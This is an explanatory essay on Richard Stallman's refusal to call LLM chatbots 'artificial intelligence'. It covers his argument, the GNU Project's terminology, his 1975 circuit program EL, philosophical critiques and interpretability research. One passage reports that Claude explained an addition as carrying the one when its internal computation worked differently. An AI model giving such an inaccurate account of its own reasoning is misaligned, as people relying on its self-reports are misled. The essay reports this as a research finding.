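# Richard Stallman's objection to calling chatbots "artificial intelligence"

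## What does Stallman say about chatbots, and why does the name matter to him?

Richard Stallman (born 1953) is an American programmer who founded the free software movement. Since 2023 he has argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT should not be called "artificial intelligence", because the large language models (LLMs) behind them do not know or understand anything. He worked at the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1971 to 1984, and he still uses the term for programs that, in his view, do understand something.

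Stallman wrote one of those programs in 1975 with Gerald Sussman, an MIT professor. It worked out the voltages and currents in an electrical circuit. He explained how in a March 2025 interview, available in English as Schestowitz's *Transcript of Richard Stallman's Interview With Manuel Cuda News in Italy* (2025). The program applied Ohm's law, and the rule that the currents entering a junction equal the currents leaving it, at one spot after another. Transistors were harder because each can be in any of several states. The program guessed a state, worked out what followed, and went back to change its guesses when it reached a contradiction. Stallman says he learned to understand circuits by imitating it.

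In 1983 he announced the GNU Project to write a complete operating system that its users would control. Free software, in his sense, gives users four freedoms, whatever its price: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to copy it, and to distribute changed versions. He founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF) in 1985. In 2019 he resigned as its president, and from MIT, after comments on the Jeffrey Epstein case that many people read as defending abusers. He calls the affair a misunderstanding, according to FOSS Force's *Seven Years After, Stallman Is Still Stallman* (2026), and he is again on the FSF's board.

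### How an LLM produces text

A chatbot is a product built around an LLM. At each step, the LLM takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the voltage across the resistor is", the word "equal" might get a high probability, "five" a lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

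The probabilities come from training. Engineers start with a neural network, which is in effect a huge collection of adjustable numbers, and run it over trillions of tokens from websites, books and program code. At each position, the network predicts the next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Anything the network encodes about grammar or Ohm's law is there because it improved the predictions, not because someone wrote it in.

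A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They give it sample conversations to imitate. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the network towards the kind the raters prefer. More recently, they have also given models many mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, and reinforced the correct attempts. The finished chatbot often has tools too, such as web search.

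In the March 2025 interview, Stallman said that LLMs look at lots of text and say what word would probably come next. This accurately describes the output step but leaves out the later training, some of which rewards true answers over false ones. The omission matters because his argument relies on this description.

### The argument in five steps

Stallman usually makes the argument aloud and in a few sentences. Laid out in order, it runs as follows:

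1. Intelligence is the ability to know or understand things, at least within some domain.
2. LLMs know nothing and understand nothing.
3. So LLMs, and the chatbots built on them, are not intelligent.
4. Calling them "artificial intelligence" leads people to assume that they understand what they write, and therefore to believe it.
5. So people should refuse to call them that.

Step 1 does not require human-level intelligence. At Georgia Tech in January 2026, Stallman said that a system able to know and understand everything people can would have human-level intelligence, but that lower levels count too. A program that understood only circuits would pass. His complaint is that chatbots fail even at that level, not that they fall short of people.

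He supports step 2 by arguing that LLMs arrange words without access to their meaning, and so cannot notice when a sentence is false. He treats their errors as a symptom of this, not as the basis of his argument. The GNU Project's *Words to Avoid (or Use with Care)*, a list of terms the project considers loaded or confusing, has an entry on "artificial intelligence" that cites Sussman, Stallman's old collaborator, for the view that ChatGPT should not be called that. A later wording, reproduced in HardenedBSD's *Artificial intelligence*, attributes the problem to "an inherent limitation due to the fundamental approach these systems use", which implies that a chatbot with far fewer errors would still understand nothing.

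Step 4 is a different kind of claim, about how a word affects the people who hear it. Stallman gives the example of a lawyer who asked a chatbot for court decisions relevant to his case. The chatbot produced plausible references to decisions that did not exist. The lawyer reasoned that it must know because it was an artificial intelligence, so he put the references in his filing, and he became a laughing stock when the judge found out.

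Stallman names no case, but the story resembles *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers in June 2023 over citations that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, told the court he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. His trust was certainly misplaced, but the case is weaker evidence that the name was to blame. The line about an intelligence that "must know" is Stallman's reconstruction, and a fluent answer formatted like a real citation might have fooled a hurried lawyer under any label.

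*Transcript of Latest Public Talk by Dr. Richard M. Stallman (RMS)* (Schestowitz, 2024) is an unofficial text of the August 2024 talk in Berlin where Stallman gave his fullest defence of step 5. He granted that the name doesn't change a system, only what people expect from it. He argued that businesses repeat the word "intelligence" many times a day and that most listeners take it in without thinking. He therefore rejects the compromise of admitting that the name is wrong but continuing to use it. He interrupts people who say "AI" and asks others to do the same.

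### What he has said since 2023

Stallman took up this position within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023, as Techrights' *New Talk* (2023) reported, he already rejected the term "AI" and compared the technology to "dissociated press", the name of an old command in his text editor, Emacs, that makes nonsense by splicing together overlapping scraps of a document. (Techrights is a site that openly supports him, and it published the Berlin and Italian transcripts too.)

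Stallman had his whole argument in place by the autumn of 2023, when he spoke in Biel, Switzerland, at an event for the GNU Project's fortieth birthday. FOSS Force's *Richard Stallman Talks Red Hat, AI, and Ethical Software Licenses* (2023) reports that he called chatbots "bullshit generators" and refused them any name containing the word "intelligence", because such a name encourages people to believe the output. He added reasons and examples in the Berlin talk of 2024 and the Italian interview of March 2025. In the autumn of 2025 he spoke to about 400 people in Munich. According to Ermert, in *Richard Stallman*, he asked them to distinguish chatbots from other machine learning, which he said can be intelligent within a limited scope.

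At Georgia Tech on 23 January 2026, Stallman offered a new label, "pretend intelligence". This is a small retreat from his position in Biel, where he had wanted to keep the word "intelligence" away from chatbots, though the new label qualifies it with "pretend". His most recent long statement is an email exchange with Hall, published on 30 August 2026 in *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*. When Hall asked whether truly open AI models were possible, Stallman replied that he was sure he had never called them "AI", repeated the definition in step 1, and said that LLMs "have no intelligence".

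Between 2023 and 2026, Stallman changed his vocabulary a little but hardly changed his argument. His definition stayed nearly the same, as did his explanation of why chatbots state falsehoods. In his August 2026 answer, he doesn't mention how the models had changed in those three years. Part of the reason may be that he does not use them. He told the Berlin audience that he had no experience with such systems and relied on what he read, because using them would mean running nonfree software and handing his computing to someone else's server.

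He also keeps a short page on his personal website about why people should not use ChatGPT. Readers on the forum Hacker News discussed it in the winter of 2025–26, in a thread that the site frontpage mirrors. As they quoted it, the page contains all five steps of his argument. It opens with the sentence 'ChatGPT is not "intelligence", so please don't call it "AI"', then gives the definition, claims that ChatGPT has no idea that words can mean anything, and asks readers to spread the word that such systems do not merit trust. *GNU Stallman, Originally from AI Research, Severely Criticized ChatGPT*, a blog post that goes through the page in order, reports that the page then objects that users cannot get a copy of ChatGPT and can reach it only through a server. Stallman presents this as another reason to reject ChatGPT, unrelated to intelligence.

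### The free software complaint

People who use ChatGPT send text to a company's computers and get text back. They don't have the program's source code, or even an executable copy. Stallman calls this "Service as a Software Substitute" (SaaSS), meaning that you do your own computing on someone else's server, with a program you cannot change. He objects to it even when the program is free software, because the copy on the server belongs to whoever runs the server, and only they can modify it. In Berlin he told people not to entrust their computing even to his own server or the GNU Project's. He doesn't object to using a server to publish something or to read what someone else has published.

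Stallman joked to the Italian interviewer that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, should first rename itself OpenLLM, since it offers an LLM and not an artificial intelligence. Then it should become SecretLLM, since it does not publish the code. (Separately, he has long disliked the word "open" for software.) In an email from a September 2023 thread, he also objected that when developers train ChatGPT on what its users type, the users are not collaborating as Wikipedia's editors do, because they have not chosen to contribute.

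Stallman's objection to the name is separate from his concern for users' freedom. He counts the recommendation engines of social media platforms as real artificial intelligence, although companies run them on their own servers and, he thinks, do great harm with them. In January 2026, Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM* reported him saying that, as far as he could tell, no LLM was free software. By August he had heard of one that seemed to be, "including the training inputs". He told Hall that the free software movement would call it free if that checked out, but added, "Alas, that doesn't make it 'intelligence'."

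In Berlin, Stallman was unsure how the four freedoms applied to LLMs. Freedom to change a program normally requires its source code, the form in which programmers write it, but nobody writes the numbers inside a trained network or can read them like code. He suggested that the freedom to continue the training might be enough, if approximate control was the most anyone could hope for. About a year later, in Munich, he said that the FSF was close to publishing criteria for a free LLM.

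The complaints overlap on one point, trust. At Georgia Tech, he described the marketing of "AI" as a campaign to make people trust their lives and activities to these systems and to the big companies that control them. Someone who believes a chatbot because it is called "AI" is relying on a program that, in Stallman's view, understands nothing, and is also giving up control to the program's owner.

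### What he wants done, and what he has not said

Stallman's first remedy is to refuse the name. He also repeatedly proposes a mandatory label. In Biel he proposed that anyone who publishes text generated wholly or partly by an LLM should have to label it as such and warn readers not to believe it. He repeated the idea in March 2025, as a matter for legislation. In Berlin he thought chatbot output might be harmless if such warnings appeared throughout it, though he was not sure. In the Italian interview he said LLMs may be tolerable "provided that nobody believes what they say".

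The label goes further than an ordinary disclosure rule because it indicates how much to trust the text as well as where it came from. Taken literally, it would put the same warning on a paragraph that a careful editor had checked line by line. But it addresses step 4 directly, and someone who thinks chatbots are intelligent could still support it, given how often chatbots have been wrong.

Stallman wants governments to address other harms through general laws that prohibit harmful uses, such as deepfakes, whatever program is used. Fraud, similarly, is a crime whether the fraudster uses a pen or a text editor. He opposes putting such prohibitions into software licences because that would let private companies make rules for society. He also says no website should use a chatbot for a job that depends on accuracy.

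These statements all concern misplaced trust, company control and particular abuses. Stallman does not take a position in them on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction, and his low opinion of chatbots does not show what he thinks about future systems. When the Berlin audience asked what he would say to people who believe that AI is sentient and equal to us, he answered that the real AI systems he knew of were very narrow, with nothing like the breadth of a human mind, and that the first step with chatbots was to stop calling them AI. In an undated remark that a commenter quoted in a social media thread with Gargron, he begins with "I can't foretell the future" and then immediately returns to what ChatGPT does not understand.

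## Which systems does he call intelligent, and what would he call the rest?

The "Artificial Intelligence" entry of *Words to Avoid* gives the fullest account of Stallman's vocabulary. In its April 2024 wording, the GNU Project recommends five terms for systems based on trained neural networks. It treats two of them, "neural network systems" and "machine learning systems", as practically equivalent, so they share a row here.

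| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Systems that understand and reason within some domain, small or large | A program that recognises a disease in an image of tissue |
| Bullshit generators | Systems that produce smooth text which appears to assert things about the world, without understanding it | ChatGPT |
| Generative systems | Systems that make artistic works, to which "true" and "false" do not apply | A picture generator |
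| Neural network systems, or machine learning systems | Systems that train and use a neural network, whether or not they understand anything | All of the above |

The last row describes how engineers built a system, while the others describe what it produces and whether it understands anything. ChatGPT is therefore both a neural network system and a bullshit generator. (The project gives no example of a generative system, so the picture generator is only an illustration.)

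The scheme leaves some problems unresolved. The project also suggests calling ChatGPT a "generative neural network system", although it reserves "generative systems" for art. Machine learning includes methods that use no neural network, such as decision trees. A single program can also belong in two rows, since ChatGPT writes both legal citations and sonnets, and nobody can check a sonnet against the facts. The terms would work better as descriptions of particular uses than of whole programs.

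### Why a hornet recogniser counts as intelligent

The GNU Project judges whether a system knows something by validation, which means checking its output against independent facts. One of its examples is a program that detects whether an insect is an Asian hornet, a species that eats bees. Biologists can test such a program by identifying insects in photographs that are new to the program and comparing their answers with its output. If the two agree closely, the project holds that the program's output can reflect real knowledge and that this justifies the name "artificial intelligence".

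Stallman gave a similar example in the March 2025 interview that Schestowitz published. He had read in a newspaper about a program that Britain's National Health Service was trying out. He believed it recognised breast cancer in images better than human pathologists. He said of such programs that "because they really do understand something, it's correct to call them intelligence". He added that people should use each one only for the job it can do.

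The project applies the same test to the systems that choose what social media users see. The companies measure whether the recommendations increase "user engagement", and the project accepts this as validation that the systems know something about what keeps people scrolling, even though it thinks the manipulation may harm users and society.

Businesses and governments use similar systems to decide how to treat potential clients or people accused of wrongdoing. They often validate these systems carelessly, which the project warns can lead to systematic injustice. The project still calls such a system at least an "attempted artificial intelligence", because it purports to understand the people it evaluates. The project points out that an artificial intelligence can be broken or biased, just as a natural one can.

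Stallman can call a system intelligent without praising it, and he withholds the term from chatbots for reasons other than the harm they do. On his account, a recommender that makes its users miserable has a better claim to the term than a chatbot that harms nobody.

Validation shows that a system is reliable, but Stallman's definition requires it to know or understand. A thermometer's readings agree very well with independent tests, yet few people would say that it understands temperature. The project does not explain what a hornet recogniser has that a thermometer lacks. The bar for "attempted" artificial intelligence is even lower, since a system can meet it simply because someone sells it as able to understand.

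Quotations in the Hacker News thread on frontpage show that the project had revised the entry by the winter of 2025–26. "Bullshit generators" now covered LLMs in general, with ChatGPT as an example, whereas the April 2024 text had referred to "systems like ChatGPT". The passage on recognisers now referred to machine learning instead of neural networks and included two new examples: a program that judges whether a toddler may be at risk of becoming autistic, and one that judges how well an artwork matches an artist's style. The project had also cited a philosophy paper to support the word "bullshit".

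Two smaller changes make the validation test clearer. In the newer text, a system's output can reflect real knowledge "even if not with perfect accuracy", and scientists validate "the system" instead of the older text's "the output". This is closer to how scientists work, since they test a recogniser on a sample of cases and then rely on it for others. It also means that occasional mistakes do not disqualify a system from being intelligent and, if the same standard applies to chatbots, that their mistakes alone cannot disqualify them.

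### The circuit program of 1975

Stallman still offers EL, a program he wrote with Gerald Sussman, as an example of real artificial intelligence. Sussman and Stallman (1975), in *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis*, presented it as "an application of Artificial Intelligence techniques to a new and interesting domain". Other circuit analysis programs used formal methods, typically solving equations for the whole circuit together. EL made one small deduction at a time, as an engineer does when inspecting a diagram, and could explain any result by retracing its reasoning.

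*Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) explains how this worked in a rule-based version. Each rule runs when certain facts appear in a database about the circuit. For example, once the database contains the voltages at both ends of a resistor, the rule for Ohm's law can add the current through it. The system stores each new fact with a justification, which records the rule that produced it and the earlier facts that the rule used.

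For transistors, the program also had to guess. A transistor has three terminals, called the base, the emitter and the collector. In the common type, a small current into the base lets a larger current flow from the collector to the emitter.

Take a circuit, made up for illustration, with one such transistor. Its base and emitter both connect to ground, which is 0 V. A 1 kΩ resistor connects its collector to a 10 V supply. To keep things simple, suppose that the transistor can only be conducting or off. The reasoning then goes like this:

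1. The program guesses that the transistor is conducting. That requires about 0.6 V between the base and the emitter.
2. Both terminals are at 0 V, so the program deduces that the voltage between them is 0 V. This contradicts the guess.
3. The program withdraws the guess, along with anything it deduced from it, and guesses that the transistor is off.
4. No current flows into the collector of a transistor that is off, so none flows through the resistor. By Ohm's law, the voltage across the resistor is 1,000 Ω × 0 A = 0 V.
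5. The collector is therefore at 10 V − 0 V = 10 V. Nothing contradicts this, so the program keeps the answer.

The justifications matter more in larger circuits. Ten transistors with two possible states each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of states. Suppose the program has guessed a state for all ten before it finds a contradiction in the first guess. A simple search would change its most recent guess first, and could go through all 512 combinations of the other nine before it returned to the first.

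EL could instead trace the contradiction back through the justifications to the two connections to ground and the guess about the first transistor. Nothing about the other nine transistors was involved, so the program could rule out that guess for good, eliminating 512 combinations at once. If a contradiction depended on several guesses, the program could rule out that combination of guesses. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed backtracking.

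EL illustrates what Stallman means by understanding. It could give the reasons that had actually produced its answers, and it could detect a conflict among its own conclusions. He complains that LLMs lack the second ability. FOSS Force quotes him as saying that they "don't notice if their algorithm produced text that is simply mistaken".

In the thread on frontpage, one commenter doubted that a chess program understands chess or that Google Maps understands roads, since people develop the models and the computer only searches and evaluates. The same objection applies to EL, whose programmers knew Ohm's law and wrote it as a rule. Stallman could fairly reply that engineering students also learn Ohm's law from someone else.

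EL and the hornet recogniser also count as intelligent for different reasons. EL qualifies because of how it reasons, which anyone can inspect. A neural network usually has no comparable chain of reasons to inspect, and the GNU Project accepts it because its results are reliable. Stallman judges chatbots, like EL, by how they work.

### What "bullshit" means here

"Bullshit" has had a technical meaning in philosophy since the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, a liar tries to make others believe something he thinks is false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who hasn't done the reading but talks confidently in class is bullshitting even if he happens to get everything right. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter always tries to hide what he is up to.

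That blog post takes its title from the paper that the GNU Project now cites, by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow. Stallman was already calling chatbots "bullshit generators" in autumn 2023, and their paper came out in June 2024, so he did not get the phrase from them. But on his page about ChatGPT he now gives a reason much like theirs, that the program generates output "with indifference to the truth".

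Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Someone who produces "hard" bullshit intends to mislead the audience about what he is doing. "Soft" bullshit needs no such intention, only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions:

- If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it does not intend to tell the truth.
- If it does have intentions, they come from its design. Its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text, so it aims at that and not at accuracy.

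"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that a rock doesn't care about truth either, but replies that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like statements of fact. The paper is less definite about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive. It suggests that ChatGPT's function is to pass for a normal partner in conversation and that this function might count as such an intention, but says this depends on controversial views about the mind.

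The second half of the argument is easier to challenge, because it depends on what developers train the systems to do. The three philosophers knew that OpenAI planned to train its models in step-by-step reasoning, which developers now do routinely. They doubted that this would fully solve the problem, and they were unsure whether the result would still be an LLM "rather than some broader form of AI".

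The paper also supports less of Stallman's position than the citation suggests. Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who understands his own words. An advertising copywriter, for example, may not care whether a slogan is true and still know exactly what it means. Indifference to truth is therefore no evidence that a system lacks understanding, which is Stallman's reason for refusing to call it intelligent. At most, the paper shows that "bullshit generator" is a fair description, and someone could accept that description and still call the generator intelligent.

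Another complaint is that the word "bullshit" treats a program as a person. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature site, points out that Frankfurt's theory is about what a speaker ought to care about. It argues that a language model has no beliefs or goals, so it isn't a speaker failing to meet that standard, and that blaming it for bullshitting invites false expectations and confuses people about who is responsible.

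The idea of soft bullshit answers part of this, since it requires no hidden agenda and no intention to deceive. Stallman's noun also helps, because a "generator" of bullshit need not be a bullshitter, any more than a printing press that prints lies is a liar. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater still define bullshit in terms of a speaker who is indifferent to the truth, and it is odd to call something indifferent if it could never have cared. The word fits best when it describes the text, or a person who passes the text on without checking it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a similar point about a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT.

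Some people who share Stallman's dislike of the marketing are stricter about terms than he is. Kühn (2025), in *Anthropomorphization Cedes Ground to Artificial Intelligence & LLM Ballyhoo*, objects even to "chat bot", which Stallman uses all the time, as "anthropomorphic hyperbole". Kühn, a former executive director of the Free Software Foundation, instead writes "LLM-backed user-interactive systems", and concedes that readers may find the phrase convoluted. The wiki page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* suggests shorter neutral terms, such as "text generator" and "predictive text model". These terms imply nothing about how a program's output relates to truth, but they also don't warn people against believing it, which is the main thing Stallman wants from a name.

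### "Hallucination"

People commonly say that a chatbot has hallucinated when it describes a court case or a book that does not exist. The GNU Project rejects the word, saying that it presumes some understanding of what the output means and that hallucinating requires consciousness, "which these systems totally lack".

Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a better argument against the word "hallucination". Someone who hallucinates seems to perceive a thing that isn't there, but an LLM doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests that a normal process has gone wrong, whereas an LLM produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, by choosing likely continuations. They think the word could also mislead developers in practice. Developers who believe that a chatbot is misperceiving its sources may expect to fix the problem by connecting it to better ones, and they reported that such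 attempts had worked poorly.

The project's appeal to consciousness is harder to assess because the project doesn't argue for it. The rest of Stallman's scheme doesn't depend on consciousness either. He says that EL understood circuits but doesn't suggest that it was conscious. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, a chatbot's lack of consciousness cannot show that it understands nothing.

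Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a conference paper by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni. They argue that many terms in the field carry both a narrow technical meaning and a broader, often human one at the same time. Their examples include "hallucination" and also "language model", which Stallman recommends as the accurate name.

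### Music, pretence and OpenAI

Stallman was less certain about music. In the interview that Schestowitz published, Manuel Cuda said he made songs with two online services, Suno and Udio, neither of which Stallman had heard of. Stallman doubted that they were intelligent but called it "a difficult case", because a melody is neither true nor false, so nobody can object that its notes are deceptive. He was not sure whether it made sense to call such systems artificial intelligence, only that Cuda was not communicating with anything that understood the words.

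The GNU Project already called these programs "generative systems", though Stallman did not use the term in his answer. His hesitation follows from the validation test, which needs some fact to compare the output with. Under the revised entry, a program that judges whether a painting matches an artist's style can count as an artificial intelligence, because experts can check its answers, while a program that paints a convincing new picture in the same style is only a generative system.

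Stallman introduced a simpler label, "pretend intelligence" or PI, at Georgia Tech in January 2026. According to FOSS Force's report of the talk, he said that a system that can really understand statements in some domain may be real artificial intelligence within that domain, but "if it can't, then it's pretend intelligence". Unlike "bullshit generator", the label can replace "AI" in almost any sentence, and people can use it in front of children or in a committee.

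It is also less precise. Taken literally, it would cover Suno and Udio, which the entry puts in a category of their own. It might also cover the carelessly validated systems that judge people, which the entry calls "attempted" artificial intelligence. And it has the same problem as "bullshit", because pretending is something people do. Stallman can avoid this problem by saying that the companies are pretending, which fits his complaint about their marketing.

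In the March 2025 interview, after joking about renaming OpenAI, Stallman said that "the name OpenAI is two lies", one about "open" and one about "AI". He exaggerated the charge about openness by saying that the company does not publish the code "at all". OpenAI had released the code and trained weights of an early model, GPT-2, in 2019, but it kept the models behind ChatGPT to itself. The charge about "AI" depends on his definition of intelligence and on his claim that LLMs understand nothing.

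## Does the argument show that chatbots are not intelligent?

Step 3 of Stallman's argument follows from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it must reject either his definition of intelligence or his claim that LLMs know and understand nothing. The definition is defensible, although AI research did not start with it. The claim about LLMs is harder to defend, mainly because of the other systems that Stallman is willing to call intelligent.

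### What the founders of the field asked for

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request made in August 1955, when four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it", but it does not define intelligence. A mailing list attached to the proposal comes closer to a definition. The list, which must date from the workshop or later because it includes participants, describes the aim as building machines whose behaviour "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

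By that standard, ChatGPT was artificial intelligence from the day of its release. Most people would call a person intelligent if they could answer questions about law and chemistry and write a working program, even if some of the answers were wrong. The standard doesn't require the machine to understand anything. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* objects that definitions like this one "duck the question" of whether behaviour that indicates intelligence in a person also indicates it in a machine. Philosophers use "weak AI" for the view that machines can act intelligently and "strong AI" for the view that such actions can be real intelligence. Stallman in effect reserves the term "artificial intelligence" for strong AI, though he would apply it to a system that is intelligent in only one narrow domain.

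The founders did care about more than outward behaviour. They wanted machines to form concepts, and Marvin Minsky hoped to build one that contained an abstract model of its surroundings and could try out solutions in that model before acting. But they also speculated in their proposal that "a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words" according to rules, and Stallman's complaint about chatbots is that they only manipulate words.

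Stallman can reply that the GNU Project entry describes what "intelligence" normally means, not what the founders meant by it. Step 4 concerns ordinary listeners, who don't know how the 1955 grant proposal used the term. A technical definition doesn't help a lawyer who has never heard of it and trusts invented citations because they came from an "intelligence". This is a good reason to be careful with the term in public, but a weaker reason to correct a computer scientist who uses it as the name of a field and doesn't infer from it that the systems understand anything.

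"Artificial" can mean real but man-made, as in an artificial lake, or imitation, as in an artificial flower. When Slashdot reported Stallman's proposal of "pretend intelligence", one commenter objected that "artificial intelligence" already means that. Someone who uses the term in the imitation sense is not endorsing the claim that ChatGPT is intelligent. How many people take it to mean real intelligence is an empirical question, and Stallman's evidence on it is an anecdote.

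### The AI effect, and a critic who goes further

Defenders of AI often appeal to the "AI effect", which is people's tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute-force search. Reading printed text was once a research problem in AI and is now a feature of scanners.

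This criticism fits Stallman poorly. If he kept raising his standard for intelligence, he should have stopped calling EL, his 1975 circuit program, intelligent long ago, since anyone can read exactly how it works. He still calls it intelligent. He also accepts hornet recognisers and recommendation engines, which can do far less than ChatGPT. His standard is low and has not changed. A fairer criticism is that he hasn't rechecked whether LLMs now meet it.

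Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the term "artificial intelligence" for every technology. She helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for LLMs, meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term even in 1955, when it was used to group unrelated problems for a funder and to distinguish the project from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend products, match faces and generate text. In her view, the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. She accepts that it names a research field, with its own conferences and journals.

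Bender and Stallman both refuse to call ChatGPT "AI", but her reason also counts against his own use of the term. He applies it to EL and to a hornet recogniser, which work in almost entirely different ways. Her argument is less convincing when applied to LLMs. She writes that the systems under the label are all purpose-built, but a single LLM can translate a letter, write a program and work through a physics problem.

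### Does predicting the next word rule out understanding?

Stallman supports step 2 mainly by describing LLMs as predicting which word would probably come next. This describes the output but explains little about how the network produces it, because training rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them.

Suppose a network reliably completes sums of two eight-digit numbers. There are about 8 quadrillion such pairs, far more than the trillions of tokens in its training text, so it cannot have memorised all the answers. Something in the network must be adding, so the network would be adding as well as predicting the next token.

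Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, make this point more generally, arguing that people who infer from the simple training goal that LLMs merely memorise misunderstand how optimisation works. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, compares LLMs with brains, which at the lowest level just fire neurons. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people mean nothing by their words. But Rapaport thinks it is unclear whether LLMs understand language, and he says they work with relations among words, not between words and the world. To show the danger, he borrows the example that a reader may well come across "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", though only the second is true.

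Finding out what a network is doing requires looking inside it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Single neurons in an LLM often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network. Its units, called features, tend to match recognisable concepts. The researchers then traced how features influenced one another in producing an answer.

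In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had some direct association between Dallas and Austin, but the changed answer shows that it was using an internal representation of the state as well.

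On a very small scale, this resembles EL's chains of deduction. Another result from the same study favours Stallman. Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school. Unlike EL's explanations, this did not match the actual reasoning. The researchers said their research method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

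Keller and Eisenmann review a wider body of research and similarly report that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts and that LLMs contain circuits that support multi-step reasoning. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that an LLM only encodes which words tend to appear next to each other.

It need not persuade someone who thinks that meaning can't be found inside a network. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes this view, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of words lies in what people do with them. On this view, an internal representation has significance only because people interpret it, so a richer one brings the system no closer to meaning. If so, no discovery about Texas features could show that Claude means anything by "Texas". But a hornet recogniser and EL don't take part in human practices either, so if Stallman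 adopted this view, he would have to stop calling them artificial intelligence.

### Potemkin understanding

Some experiments support Stallman. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work on people. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise and write one, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few predictable ways. A handful of good questions can rule out those misunderstandings.

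The researchers made this precise. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that sorts every possible example into valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them also agrees with it everywhere else, and if no smaller set would do. An LLM might have an interpretation that no human would have, so it could agree with f* on every keystone question and still go wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

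In the opening example of "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked whether it rhymes, correctly answers that it doesn't. A person who gave that explanation would not normally make that mistake.

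The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how well a model could use a concept that it had defined correctly:

| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
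| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

(For the first task, the paper reports a score of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.)

They also had models produce examples and then, in a separate query, judge whether the examples were valid. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the same scale, which means its answers conflicted about a third of the time.

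This is good evidence that you can infer less from an LLM's correct definition than from a student's, but weaker evidence that LLMs understand nothing. A model that sorts examples correctly 72% of the time, when guessing would get 50%, has learned something about the concept. The researchers did not give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would reliably spot it in online forum posts. The models are also old now. Two that were trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, already had the lowest rates of self-contradiction, at 0.03 and 0.04, but o3-mini still scored 0.66 on a broader automated test.

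An older dispute, which Keller and Eisenmann recount, suggests how failures like these can arise. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what that person believes is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original test, often failed the changed one. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared if the story spelled out what being transparent implied. In those cases the model lacked a fact about bags, and could work out what the person believed once it was given that fact. It is therefore more accurate to say that the model understands some things and not others than to say that it understands nothing.

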